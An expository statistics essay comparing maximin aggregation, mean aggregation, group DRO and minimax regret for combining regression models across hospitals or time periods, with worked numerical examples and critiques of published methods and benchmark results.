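Guo also asserts the converse, that a maximin coefficient significantly different from zero indicates that the input's effect is positive in all groups or negative in all groups. He interprets tests on yeast genes this way. The converse is false, even when the true coefficients are known exactly. The table gives some small cases with two hospitals and two inputs of variance 1.

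| Coefficients in the two hospitals | Correlation of the inputs | Mean | Maximin effect | Worst V, mean | Worst V, maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) and (0, 2) | 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 2) and (2, −1) | 0 | (1.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 0.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 0.5 | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5) | 0 | 0.75 |

When the two hospitals have coefficients (2, 0) and (0, 2), each input matters in only one hospital. Both rules keep both inputs at half strength. In the first hospital, a coefficient of 1 on the first input explains 3 of the 4 units of variance, but the coefficient of 1 on the irrelevant second input adds 1 unit of error, which leaves a net 2 units explained. The result is the same in the second hospital, with the inputs' roles swapped. A model that removed both inputs because neither matters in both hospitals would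 explain nothing in either.

Maximin aggregation removed the second input for hospitals A and B because A's signal would have caused a loss at B with no gain there to offset it. When the hospitals have complementary signals, maximin can keep both, because each hospital gains more from its own signal than the small loss it takes from the other's.

*Confidence Intervals for Maximin Effects* contains a larger example of the same kind in its main simulation, though it uses the example for another purpose. The simulation has as many groups as inputs, up to 80 of each, and in group g only input g has an effect, with coefficient 1. The inputs are independent with variance 1. No two groups share any signal, so a rule that ignored effects missing from some groups would have to return zero. By the closest-point theorem, the maximin effect gives every input the coefficient 1/p, where p is the number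 of inputs, which is also the mean of the group coefficients. It explains a variance of 1/p in each group, out of a possible 1, which is very little with 80 groups but still positive in every group.

An input can keep a nonzero coefficient even when its effect changes sign between groups and the inputs are uncorrelated. For example, if the coefficients are (1, 2) in one hospital and (2, −1) in the other, both rules give the second input a coefficient of 0.5. The best model without that input is (1, 0), and its worst explained variance across the two hospitals is 1, compared with 2.5 for the model that keeps it.

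Correlation between the inputs can make the two rules give different coefficients. For the coefficients (1, 1) and (1, −1), the mean is (1, 0) whatever the correlation. When the correlation is 0.5, patients with a high first input tend to have a high second input as well. In the second hospital, the second input lowers the outcome, so an extra unit of the first input goes with an average increase of only half a unit in the outcome. The mean predicts a full unit, and this overestimate reduces the explained variance there to 0. The maximin coefficient of −0.5 on the second input reduces this overestimate and raises the explained variance in the second hospital to 0.75, but lowers it in the first hospital from 2 to 0.75.

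For any correlation ρ between −1 and 1, the maximin effect in this example is (1, −ρ) and explains 1 − ρ² in both hospitals. If the patients change so that ρ goes from 0.5 to −0.5, the second coefficient goes from −0.5 to 0.5, even though the second input works as before in both hospitals. Reading this coefficient as the effect of the second input would therefore be seriously misleading.

### Recording the same inputs differently

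Whether a signal counts as common also depends on which variables the hospitals record. Suppose the two inputs are systolic and diastolic blood pressure, x₁ and x₂, each rescaled to have variance 1. With coefficients (1, 1) in the first hospital and (1, −1) in the second, the signals are x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. If the hospitals recorded this sum and difference instead, the coefficients would be (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the hospitals would have complementary signals and no shared coefficient.

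These descriptions are equivalent, and the maximin predictions are the same under both. If x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.5, their sum has variance 3 and their difference has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated. Maximin aggregation weights them in inverse proportion to these variances, which gives

¼(x₁ + x₂) + ¾(x₁ − x₂) = x₁ − ½x₂,

the same model as before. Equal weights give x₁. Did the mean keep the one signal that both hospitals share, or half of each of two signals that they don't? Both answers are right.

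The same difficulty affects any method whose predictions stay the same when the inputs are rewritten in this way. Keeping exactly the shared coefficients means predicting with x₁ in one version of the data and predicting zero for everyone in the other, so no such method can do it in both.

### One score that works in every group

Maximin aggregation does preserve something common to all groups, but it is a single score, X·b*, where b* is the maximin effect. Take any group and regress its outcomes on this score alone. With a shared covariance matrix Σ, the slope is

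k_g = b*ᵀΣb_g / b*ᵀΣb*.

The proof of the closest-point theorem showed that b*ᵀΣb_g is at least b*ᵀΣb* in every group. So if the maximin effect isn't zero, the slope is at least 1 in every group, and it equals 1 in every group with a positive weight. Medical statisticians call this the calibration slope, and a slope below 1 means that a model's predictions are too extreme. A maximin model's predictions are therefore never too extreme in any of the groups used to fit it, though they can be too moderate in some.

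For any model, the explained variance in a group is the variance of the predictions times (2k_g − 1), so it is negative when the slope k_g is below one half. The mean's slopes average 1 across the groups, so unless they all equal 1, at least one group has a slope below 1 and gets predictions that are too extreme. The slopes are 1.69 for hospital A and 0.31 for hospital B. Because B's slope is below one half, the mean did worse there than no model.

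This guarantee corresponds to a list of shared coefficients only under certain conditions. Write each group's coefficients as b_g = c + r_g, where c holds the shared coefficients, with zeros elsewhere, and r_g holds the rest. The maximin effect is exactly c if and only if two things are true:

1. Some non-negative weights that sum to one make the remainders r_g cancel to zero.
2. In every group, cᵀΣr_g ≥ 0, meaning that the predictions from the remainder are not negatively correlated with those from the shared part.

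Cancellation puts c in the hull, and the correlation condition ensures that moving from c towards any group's coefficients cannot bring the model closer to the origin. Meinshausen and Bühlmann apply this condition to contaminated data, in which most observations follow one coefficient vector and a few follow others. The common vector is already in the hull, so it is the maximin effect if all the contaminating vectors satisfy the condition.

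Complementary signals fail the cancellation condition, since no weighted average of (2, 0) and (0, 2) is zero. The pair (1, 1) and (1, −1) fails the correlation condition when ρ is 0.5. The mean equals c if the remainders cancel under equal weights, regardless of the correlations. Averaging therefore isolates the shared coefficient for this second pair, while maximin aggregation gives a different estimate that protects the worse-off hospital.

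The 50 recordings are a favourable case for maximin aggregation. Waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over a full recording, so the correlation condition holds as long as the added waves avoid the two common frequencies. The 50 noisy estimates of 200 coefficients almost never cancel exactly, but at best approximately.

### Too few groups to cancel

A shortage of groups can make unrelated groups look as if they had something in common. Bühlmann and Meinshausen consider whether the maximin effect would usually be zero, which would make the rule useless. As an extreme case, they let the coefficient vectors of G groups point in independent, uniformly random directions. By a theorem of the mathematician James Wendel, the probability that the maximin effect is not zero is

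2^(1−G) · [C(G−1, 0) + C(G−1, 1) + … + C(G−1, p−1)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 10 inputs and 11 groups, this is 99.9%. With 20 groups, it is 50%.

They take this as reassurance that the rule is not too conservative in high dimensions, but it is also evidence against their description of what the rule keeps. The groups were constructed to have no common signal, so a rule that kept only common signals would return zero. With 11 groups, the rule almost always returns a model that predicts better than no model in all 11. In a twelfth group drawn in the same way, the model's predictions would be as likely to correlate negatively with the outcome as positively. A non-zero maximin effect is therefore weak evidence of a shared signal unless the groups considerably outnumber the inputs.

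Adding a group can make the test stricter. The nearest point of a larger hull is at the same distance from the origin or closer, so a new group leaves the maximin effect unchanged or shortens it. Bühlmann and Meinshausen point out that this protects the maximin effect against outliers. If a third hospital with the coefficients (1, 300) joined A and B, the maximin effect would stay at (1, 0), while the mean would move from (1, 1.5) to (1, 101). The protection is only against values that are too large in the direction of the existing model. Adding a hospital at (−1, 0) would reduce the maximin effect to zero, however many other hospitals agreed on the first coefficient.

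It also applies to the coefficient vector as a whole, not to each entry. With one hospital at (2, 0), the maximin effect is (2, 0). Adding a hospital at (0, 2) changes it to (1, 1), which is shorter but includes a new signal in the second coefficient.

### Coefficients and causes

An association can be consistent across hospitals without being causal. For example, vasopressors go with higher mortality wherever doctors give them to the sickest patients. If the measured inputs don't fully capture how sick the patients are, the coefficient on vasopressor use can be positive in every hospital, and by Guo's result the combined maximin coefficient must then be positive too. This is a reason for caution about Guo's suggestion that an input with a significant maximin coefficient "might have some causal interpretation", even though a causal effect should hold up better across hospitals than a coincidental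 association.

Suppose a drug lowers a severity score by 1 in every hospital. Doctors tend to give it to sicker patients, which adds 3 to its coefficient in one hospital and 2 in another, so the fitted coefficients are 2 and 1. Their mean is 1.5 and the maximin effect is 1, so the drug appears harmful under both rules. The true effect, −1, lies outside the convex hull of the coefficients, which is the interval from 1 to 2, so no convex combination gets closer to it than 1. The only weights that sum to one and give −1 are −2 on the first hospital and 3 on the second.

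*Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Nonconvex Optimization* (2024) minimizes the worst weighted combination of the groups' prediction errors, as group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) does, but allows negative weights. Group DRO allows only non-negative weights that sum to one. The paper proves that the best solution with negative weights is the causal model under certain identification conditions, which ensure that only the causal model is invariant, meaning roughly that it predicts equally well in every group. Some such conditions are unavoidable, because the right weights, −2 and 3, can't be determined from the fitted coefficients 2 and 1 alone. Negative weights also make the problem nonconvex and so harder to solve in general.

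A maximin coefficient of zero does not rule out a causal effect. An antibiotic may cure infections in one hospital and do nothing in another where the bacteria are resistant. If antibiotic use is the only input, its maximin coefficient is then zero. Mean aggregation would give half the first hospital's effect, which is wrong for both hospitals.

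## What happens when signals drift over time?

When data come from several hospitals, the analyst knows which group each patient belongs to. Twenty years of records from one hospital have no such labels, though the coefficients may well have changed over that time. The groups are then usually blocks of consecutive observations, which Bühlmann and Meinshausen make equal in size, and the rest of the method stays the same.

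If the coefficients change within a block, the block's fit estimates roughly their average over that block. This average lies inside the convex hull of the true coefficients, so blocks that mix periods produce a smaller hull. The smaller hull's nearest point to the origin is at least as far from the origin as the original hull's, so maximin aggregation with too few blocks can be less conservative than it should be. With a single block, the maximin estimate is the pooled fit.

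### A signal that fades and then reverses

Take again the two-input example from Meinshausen and Bühlmann, with coefficients (1, η) and independent inputs of variance 1, and suppose that η falls steadily from 6 to −4 over the training period. A model with coefficients (1, t) then has an explained variance of

V = 1 + 2tη − t².

The pooled fit uses the average coefficients, (1, 1), so its explained variance is 2η, which falls from 12 to −8 over the period and averages 2. The maximin effect, (1, 0), has an explained variance of 1 throughout. The pooled fit is better for the first 55% of the period, while η is above one half, but worse than using no model for the last 40%, when η is negative.

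Two blocks are enough to find the maximin effect here, because the average of η is 3.5 in the first half and −1.5 in the second, and the segment from (1, 3.5) to (1, −1.5) passes through (1, 0). More blocks are needed if η is negative for a shorter time. If η fell only from 6 to −1, two blocks would have averages of 4.25 and 0.75, and maximin aggregation would return (1, 0.75). That model's explained variance at the end of the period would be −1.06. Three blocks would raise this to 0.64, and four would give (1, 0) and an explained variance of 1.

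### Choosing the number of blocks

Using more blocks also leaves fewer observations in each, which makes the fits noisier. Meinshausen and Bühlmann bound how far their estimator's worst explained variance can fall below the best achievable value. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the block size, so using four times as many blocks doubles it.

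They also work out when blocks are short enough if the coefficients jump rather than drift. In their model, the coefficients take one of J values, and each observation has a small probability δ of drawing a new value at random. A stretch of constant coefficients at least twice as long as a block must contain a whole block. From this they show that 4nδJ/γ blocks are enough, with probability at least 1 − γ, as long as every value turns up often enough in the data.

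This guarantee requires many small blocks. With 100,000 observations, two possible values and a new draw every 10,000 observations on average, 90% certainty takes 800 blocks of only 125 observations each. In practice, far fewer blocks are often enough, because the proof requires blocks with constant coefficients, but mixed blocks can also work, as the example with η shows. The theorem of Bühlmann and Meinshausen requires only that the maximin effect lies in the convex hull of the blocks' average coefficients.

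δ and J are unknown in real data, so Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest choosing G by cross-validation. They split the training data at random into two halves, keeping the time order within each. For each candidate G, they divide one half into G blocks and compute the maximin fit, then divide the other half into five blocks and record the lowest variance the fit explains in any of them. After 100 random splits, they choose the G with the highest average of these minimums. Because both halves cover the same years, this procedure tests whether a model copes with past drift but cannot show how it would do in a period unlike any in the data.

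### When even the time order is no help

When nothing indicates which observations share the same coefficients, Meinshausen and Bühlmann draw each group as a random sample of m observations, and an observation can belong to several groups. Their theory for this case relies on what they call the Pareto condition. Under this condition, some set of coefficient vectors is sufficient to determine the maximin effect, and each vector in the set has at least one group consisting entirely of observations with those coefficients.

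The condition is realistic for data with a few outliers if the coefficients of the clean observations are themselves the maximin effect, because one clean group is then enough. Suppose 5% of observations are outliers. A random group of 50 contains no outliers with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so 38 groups give a 95% chance of at least one clean group. Larger groups would be less noisy, but the analyst would need 505 groups of 100, or about 85,000 groups of 200, for the same chance.

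Random groups work badly for drift. In the example where η falls from 6 to −4, the average of η in a random sample of 100 observations has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of only 0.29. With 20 such groups, the lowest average would typically be about 0.5. Maximin aggregation would return roughly (1, 0.5), whose explained variance is −3.25 by the end of the period. Two consecutive blocks do better than 20 random groups because they separate high values of η from low ones.

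### Exchange rates and annual reports

Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested time blocks on ten years of minute-by-minute prices for twelve financial futures. Their model forecasts the euro–dollar exchange rate's return over the next minute from the last five one-minute returns of all twelve instruments, which gives 60 inputs. They trained it on the first two-thirds of the data, more than half a million observations, split into the three equal blocks mentioned earlier.

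A running total of the outcome times the prediction, with predictions scaled to the same overall size, rises quickly while predictions and outcomes move together. The pooled fit's total rose steeply at the start of the training period and then levelled off, and the fit performed much worse on the later data than in training. The maximin fit's total rose more evenly during training and continued at a similar pace on the later data.

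Meinshausen and Bühlmann say that the pooled fit "overfits" because the data shift. With so many observations and only 60 coefficients, shifts do seem a better explanation than sampling noise. But they show only plots, without error figures, and the running total does not penalize predictions for being too large. In the example with η, the pooled fit's total would keep rising as long as η stayed above −1, even though its explained variance is negative whenever η is below 0. They also did not compare the maximin fit with a model fitted only to recent data. Since the pooled fit did best in the earliest years, leaving those years out might have solved much of the problem.

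Their other dataset consists of annual reports that US companies filed between 1996 and 2000. The inputs are the frequencies of up to 4,272,227 words and word pairs, and the outcome is the volatility of the company's share price over the following year, relative to its earlier volatility. They trained on 3,000 reports and tested on just over 16,000. The pooled and maximin models predicted about equally well on average, but the pooled models' results varied more between subsets of 500 reports, especially with the lasso. Pooled models also lost more accuracy between training and test data. Cross-validating the number of blocks made little difference compared with using three.

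The difference between the maximin and pooled models may be partly due to their penalties rather than to worst-case weighting. To save computation time, the maximin models used the largest possible penalty on the coefficients, while the pooled models used a penalty chosen by cross-validation. The test subsets were also random samples of reports rather than consecutive periods, so they are a poor measure of how drift affects the models' performance.

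### When the stable signal moves

The maximin effect (1, 0) ignores the second input, so it is safe against any value of η, but a change in the first coefficient, which was 1 throughout training, can still lower its explained variance. If that coefficient becomes c, the explained variance is 2c − 1. At c = 1/2 this is 0 and the model is useless, and at c = −1 it is −3.

Lazzaretto, Peters and Pfister (2024), in *Invariant Subspace Decomposition*, show a similar failure in a physical experiment. A lamp shines through two polarizing filters onto a sensor, and two LEDs shine on the sensor directly. The angle between the filters changes over time, which changes the lamp's effect on the sensor but not the LEDs' effect. The models predict the sensor reading from the brightness of the three light sources, without knowing the angle. They are trained on the first 7,000 observations and tested on the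 last 1,000, where the angle is very different.

The table gives R², the share of the outcome's variance that each fit explains. The invariant fit, proposed by Lazzaretto and colleagues, looks for combinations of inputs whose coefficients stay constant over time and whose values are uncorrelated with the remaining inputs. It predicts from those combinations alone.

| Model | R² on earlier data | R² on later data |
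|---|---|---|
| Pooled fit | 0.558 | −10.703 |
| Maximin fit | 0.477 | −2.194 |
| Invariant fit | 0.019 | 0.062 |

The maximin fit did much better than the pooled fit on the later data, but its squared error was still about three times that of predicting the mean. The lamp's effect can weaken but never reverse, so the coefficients in both models must have been far too large for the new angle. Maximin aggregation guards against the weakest effect in the training data, but the effect in the later data was even weaker than that.

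The invariant fit avoided this loss by discarding nearly all the predictive power, since most of the variation in the sensor reading comes from the lamp. The fit also depends on the constant combinations staying constant in the future. Finding these combinations takes a lot of data, and Lazzaretto and colleagues name this step as the method's main limitation.

### Giving recent data more weight

Maximin aggregation uses the time order only to form the blocks. If η had risen from −4 to 6 instead of falling from 6 to −4, the maximin effect would still be (1, 0), and the pooled fit would still be (1, 1). Yet most analysts would expect next month's η to differ between the two cases.

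The simplest way to use the time order of the data is to fit only the most recent part. In the last tenth of the original training period, η averages −3.5, so the recent fit is (1, −3.5). The table compares the explained variance of the three models for several possible future coefficients.

| Future coefficients | Pooled fit (1, 1) | Maximin effect (1, 0) | Recent fit (1, −3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
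| (1, −4) | −8 | 1 | 16.75 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | −18.25 |
| (1, 6) | 12 | 1 | −53.25 |
| (−1, −4) | −12 | −3 | 12.75 |

The recent fit is by far the best if η stays near its latest value, even if the first coefficient reverses, but by far the worst if η returns to earlier values. Suppose that η stays at −4 with probability s and is otherwise drawn afresh at random between −4 and 6. The pooled fit then has the highest average explained variance of the three if s is below 10%, the maximin effect if s is between 10% and 55%, and the recent fit if s is above 55%.

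An analyst who knows s can do better still by mixing old and new data. The best second coefficient is the expected value of η, 1 − 5s, which gives an average explained variance of 1 + (1 − 5s)². This exceeds the maximin effect's value of 1 unless s is 20%, when the two are equal. But mixing the data gives no guarantee for bad cases. At s = 50%, the coefficients are (1, −1.5) and the average explained variance is 3.25, yet explained variance drops to −19.25 if η returns to 6.

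Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, derive such weights for a general model in which many small random changes alter the data in each period. The expected extra error in the next period has two sources: the mismatch between the weighted past and the next period, and the sampling noise from relying on few observations. The best weights depend on which source dominates:

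- If sampling noise dominates, every observation should count equally, as in the pooled fit.
- If the shifts dominate and each period depends directly only on the one before, with correlation φ, the newest period should get a weight of about φ, and all the periods should share the rest equally. The compromise in the example has the same form, with s in place of φ.
- If the shifts dominate and last period's random disturbance also partly cancels out in the next, the weights should decline exponentially with age.

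The method was tested on 15 stock market indices, using a model that predicted the next day's volatility and was updated every week from 2006 to 2012. The estimated weights gave lower errors than pooling or using only the last ten weeks, but did no better than ordinary exponential weights, which many financial analysts already use. The theory assumes that the similarity between two periods depends only on the time between them, so it doesn't cover a permanent break with the past.

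Recent data can also supplement the invariant fit. Lazzaretto and colleagues estimate the constant part of the model from the full history and only the changing part from a recent window. In their simulation with ten inputs, three dimensions change, so they estimate only three numbers from the window instead of ten. This clearly reduced the prediction error with windows of 15 or 20 observations. With 100 observations, an ordinary fit to the window was about as good.

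### Tests on later years

In *Temporal Generalization* (2025), Madaan, Chopra and Cho compared several of these approaches on neural networks. Their four classification tasks come from *Wild-Time* (2022), a benchmark for changes in data over time. The networks predicted gender from American high school yearbook portraits, the topic of news headlines, the subject of research papers from their titles, and land use from satellite images. After each training period, Madaan and colleagues tested the networks on the following three to ten years.

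The worst-case method in the comparison was group DRO, which trains a single model to minimize its loss in the worst group. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (2024) explains that the benchmark adapts group DRO to drift by sliding a window along the training data and treating each window as a group. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, first on average over the future years and then in the worst of those years.

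| Method | Portraits | Headlines | Paper titles | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 92.1 / 86.7 | 69.4 / 66.5 | 42.8 / 38.1 | 32.8 / 27.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.4 / 79.8 | 67.6 / 64.6 | 40.6 / 35.4 | 30.8 / 26.1 |
| Average of past models | 87.3 / 80.7 | 68.8 / 66.2 | 41.1 / 36.2 | 28.6 / 25.3 |
| Latest model | 92.6 / 86.9 | 70.6 / 67.7 | 47.3 / 43.0 | 32.3 / 28.0 |

Group DRO was less accurate than pooled training on all four tasks, even in the worst future year, where it should help. Averaging past models also did worse than pooled training on all four. The latest model was clearly the best on paper titles and slightly ahead on headlines. On the other two tasks, its differences from pooled training were small enough to be noise.

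These results are evidence against worst-period training as a general remedy for drift, but weaker evidence about maximin aggregation itself. Group DRO minimizes the raw loss, whereas maximin aggregation maximizes the smallest explained variance, so under Group DRO a period can count as the worst merely because its examples are hard to classify. The results also don't directly test mean aggregation, because Madaan and colleagues averaged the networks' parameters rather than their predictions. The latest model still carries information from older data, because each network started from the previous period's parameters.

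Jeong and colleagues found a similar gap on the yearbook portraits with a single split, training on portraits from before 1970 and testing on later ones. Pooled training reached 80.9% accuracy and group DRO 76.4%. They then refitted the last layer of each network with weights that depended on the age of the data. Accuracy rose to 84.0% for the pooled model but fell to 76.2% for group DRO. Group DRO was the only one of the eleven training methods they tried that didn't improve, though its small decline is well within the variation between runs.

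If drift follows a trend, one might also extrapolate it beyond the latest model, which can mean leaving the convex hull of past models. Madaan and colleagues tried this, and it did worse than the latest model on all four tasks. In a further test on summarizing news, they used future data to choose the step size. The best step was often shorter than the trend implied, and sometimes went backwards. On news text, shrinking the latest model's parameters by about 4% worked slightly better than leaving them alone, but on the four tasks in the table, not shrinking them worked best.

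Two newer methods still optimize for the worst case, but only among futures that seem plausible given the recent past. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* fits a model to each period, builds a set of possible future models around the newest one, and chooses the model that does best in the worst of these futures. *Don't Look Back in Anger* (2025) assumes a limit on how far the next period's distribution can be from each past one, and uses that limit to derive the best weights on past data. The analyst can set the limit by checking which value would have led to good decisions. But if the mean of the data follows a random walk, a fixed limit may hold only with high probability, in which case the paper's guarantees do not apply directly.

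## Worst case of what: error, explained variance or regret?

Group DRO uses a model's error to determine which group is worst, while maximin aggregation uses explained variance, so the worst group can differ between the two methods. Some statisticians instead define the worst group as the one with the largest regret, which is a model's error in a group minus the error of the best available model for that group. The three criteria can lead to very different models from the same group estimates.

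### Three baselines

Suppose that the groups share the covariance matrix Σ and that group g has true coefficients b_g and noise variance σ_g². Using β in place of b_g adds

D_g(β) = (β − b_g)ᵀΣ(β − b_g)

to the squared error. This is the squared distance between β and b_g, measured with Σ. All three criteria consist of D_g(β) plus a constant for each group, because each one is the squared error minus a baseline:

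| Quantity to minimize | Formula | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | D_g(β) + σ_g² | 0 |
| Explained variance, with a minus sign | D_g(β) − b_gᵀΣb_g | error of predicting zero |
| Regret | D_g(β) | error of the group's best model |

Freni and colleagues use this fact to fit random forests under all three criteria with the same optimization method, changing only the constants. The mean of the coefficients gives the best average whatever the constants are, but which coefficients give the best worst case depends on the constants.

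Meinshausen and Bühlmann describe the maximin effect as a "minimax regret" solution because its criterion compares a model's error with the error of predicting zero, but later authors mostly reserve "regret" for comparisons with the best available model.

### Three hospitals with effects of 0.5, 1 and 3

Suppose a single input has variance 1, the noise is equal in three hospitals, and the true coefficients there are 0.5, 1 and 3. The mean is 1.5, and the maximin effect is 0.5, the coefficient closest to zero. An estimate of 1.75, halfway between the two extremes, minimizes the largest regret. The table lists the hospitals' results in order of their effects.

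| Rule | β | Explained variance | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 0.5 | 0.25, 0.75, 2.75 | 0, 0.25, 6.25 |
| Mean | 1.5 | −0.75, 0.75, 6.75 | 1, 0.25, 2.25 |
| Minimax regret | 1.75 | −1.31, 0.44, 7.44 | 1.56, 0.56, 1.56 |

A model can explain at most 0.25 units of variance in the first hospital, but up to 9 in the third. To explain the full 0.25, maximin aggregation explains 6.25 less than the maximum in the third hospital. Minimax regret gives a unit of lost accuracy the same weight in both hospitals, so its model does worse than no model in the first.

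The rules also react differently when a fourth hospital joins:

| Effects | Mean | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 1, 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| 0.5, 1, 3, 30 | 8.625 | 0.5 | 15.25 |
| 0.5, 1, 3, −0.1 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.45 |

With a coefficient of 15.25, the explained variance in the hospital with an effect of 3 falls to −141. Meinshausen and Bühlmann considered minimax regret, which they called "pred-maximin", but rejected it because a few extreme coefficient vectors can change it drastically. They make the same objection to the pooled fit. If the effect of 30 is a data error, they are clearly right. If it is real, the maximin model has a regret of 870 in that hospital, compared with 218 under minimax regret.

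The hospital at −0.1 hardly changes the regret solution but reduces the maximin effect to zero. Meinshausen and Bühlmann regard a zero as a useful warning that an ordinary regression could mislead, since its predictions may correlate negatively with the outcome in some groups. But an analyst who needs predictions then has to use another method.

### The closest point and the smallest ball

The maximin effect is the point of the convex hull closest to the origin. Wang and colleagues show that the minimax regret solution is the centre of the smallest ball that contains all the group models. If Σ is not the identity, this ball is an ellipsoid in coefficient space. With two groups, the centre is the midpoint, so minimax regret and mean aggregation agree. With three groups and two inputs, the group coefficients normally form a triangle. If the triangle has an obtuse angle, the centre is the midpoint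 of the longest side, and the third group has no influence on it. Otherwise the centre is equally far from all three corners.

The game between analyst and adversary from the closest-point proof explains both pictures. If the adversary first chooses weights w on the groups, the analyst's best reply is the weighted average of the b_g, whatever the constants. Knowing this, the adversary picks the weights that maximize

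- −wᵀΓw for explained variance,
- Σ w_gΓ_gg − wᵀΓw for regret,
- Σ w_g(Γ_gg + σ_g²) − wᵀΓw for squared error,

where Γ is the matrix that magging uses, with entries b_kᵀΣb_l. The regret expression is the weighted variance of the group models around their average. So under regret the adversary looks for the mixture of groups that disagree most, and under explained variance for the mixture whose average signal is weakest. All three are quadratic programmes of the same size, and all three solutions are convex combinations of the group models.

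### When one group is noisier

Only the squared-error expression contains σ_g². If the group coefficients are points on a sheet of paper and each point is raised to height σ_g above it, then by Pythagoras the squared error of β in a group is the squared distance from β, which stays on the paper, to that group's raised point. A very noisy group's point is so high that the worst-case squared error is smallest when β is directly below it.

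For two groups whose models are a squared distance d² apart, equal errors require (1 − w)²d² + σ₁² = w²d² + σ₂², where w is the weight on group 1. Therefore

w = ½ + (σ₁² − σ₂²)/(2d²),

cut off at 0 and 1. (Wang and colleagues print the formula without the 2 in the last denominator.) With equal noise, each group gets half the weight. Once the noise variances differ by d² or more, the noisier group gets all of it.

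In the three-hospital example, the squared-error solution is 1.75 when the noise variances are equal. With the effects unchanged, raising the noise variance by 5 in the hospital with an effect of 0.5 moves the solution to 0.75, and raising it by 6.25 or more moves it to 0.5. Raising it by 6.25 instead in the hospital with an effect of 3 moves the solution to 3, where the explained variance in the hospital with an effect of 0.5 is −6. In general, the solution is one group's own model if that group's noise variance is at least as large as the squared error, including noise, that its model would have in each other group.

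*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives an even simpler case. One group's outcome is always 0.1, and the other's is 0 or 1 with equal probability. An analyst must predict either 0.3 or 0.6 for everyone. The squared errors in the two groups are 0.04 and 0.29 for a prediction of 0.3, and 0.25 and 0.26 for a prediction of 0.6. Minimizing the worst error therefore leads to 0.6, which lowers the error in the random group by 0.03 but raises it in the predictable group by 0.21, whereas minimizing the worst regret leads to 0.3.

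Squared error still has some merit. If harm to patients depends on the total error, the noisy hospital is the worst off, and minimizing the largest error is a common definition of fairness between demographic groups. But most of that hospital's error will remain whatever the analyst does, and a small improvement there may greatly increase the error at the other hospitals.

Explained variance and regret both avoid this problem in regression, where the noise affects only the outcome. *Worst-case low-rank approximations*, by Fries, Reichstein and colleagues (2026), shows that explained variance does not avoid it in principal component analysis, which summarizes many measurements by the k directions that capture most of their variance. Equal noise in every direction adds kσ_g² to the variance captured in group g, so a noisy group looks well summarized and the worst-case rule ignores it. Regret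 compares the captured variance with the variance that the group's own best summary captures. Both contain the same kσ_g², so the noise cancels. Fries and colleagues conclude that regret can be the better criterion under unequal noise, even for an analyst who cares about reconstruction error.

### Is zero the right baseline?

Meinshausen and Bühlmann choose zero as the baseline because users usually want to avoid doing worse than predicting the average for everyone. This baseline suits the exchange-rate forecasts because a trader who expects a return of zero can choose not to trade, so a model with negative explained variance is worse than not trading.

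Many other baselines would be useless because the worst-case rule would always return them. This happens with any coefficient vector β₀ inside the hull, such as the pooled fit. The improvement of β over β₀ is a linear function of the group's coefficients b, because bᵀΣb cancels. If β improved on β₀ in every group, it would therefore also improve on it at every point of the hull, including b = β₀. But no β can improve on β₀ there, because β₀ is exactly right.

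Wang and colleagues prove that when the baseline lies outside the hull, the solution is the point of the hull closest to it. The baseline can be any fixed model, so a hospital network could use its existing risk score. The new model would then improve on that score in every group by at least the squared distance between the score and the hull. In the three-hospital example, a baseline coefficient of 5 would give a new coefficient of 3, while a baseline of zero gives 0.5.

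The choice of zero can be arbitrary even when it looks natural. Suppose two hospitals predict tomorrow's log creatinine from today's, with coefficients of 0.8 and 1.1. The maximin effect is 0.8. If they instead predict the change from today to tomorrow, both coefficients fall by 1, to −0.2 and 0.1. The maximin effect is then zero, so the model predicts no change, which is the same as a coefficient of 1 for tomorrow's level. The predictions differ even though the data are the same. The mean and the regret solution are both 0.95 for the level and −0.05 for the change, which give the same predictions.

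Statisticians call this consistency regression equivariance. In *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024) say that one of their main objections to explained variance is that it lacks this property. In their example, both worst-case rules return 0 when the coefficients are 1 and −1. Adding 2 to each coefficient moves the regret solution to 2 but the maximin effect only to 1.

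In the creatinine example, a doctor knows today's value and would use it as the default guess, so "no change" is a more sensible baseline than "average". When a problem has no such default, the pull towards zero is hard to justify.

### The case for regret

Regret does not require the analyst to choose a baseline, because each group's own best model serves as one. It also prevents a single group from dominating the solution, whereas one hospital without any signal reduces the maximin effect to zero. The regret solution can put all its weight on one group only if all groups have the same coefficients. Two groups can still dominate it, as the hospitals at 0.5 and 3 do.

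Regret is also easier to estimate than squared error in some settings, because subtracting the best model's error removes much of the random variation. Agarwal and Zhang study squared error with convex classes of models and treat each group as a reweighting of one training distribution. If some model is nearly the best in every group, the worst regret of the fitted model approaches its minimum at a rate of about 1/n. They construct a case where the worst squared error approaches its minimum at a rate of only about 1/√n, so halving the gap takes four times as much data instead of twice as much.

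The argument is particularly strong for treatment effects. *Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data* (Zhang, Huang and Imai, 2024) combines models from different sites that predict how much a treatment would help each person. The worst-case squared error depends on the noise in individual effects, which normally can't be estimated because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the treatment. Regret depends only on the average effect for people with given characteristics. The solution is again a weighted average of the site models.

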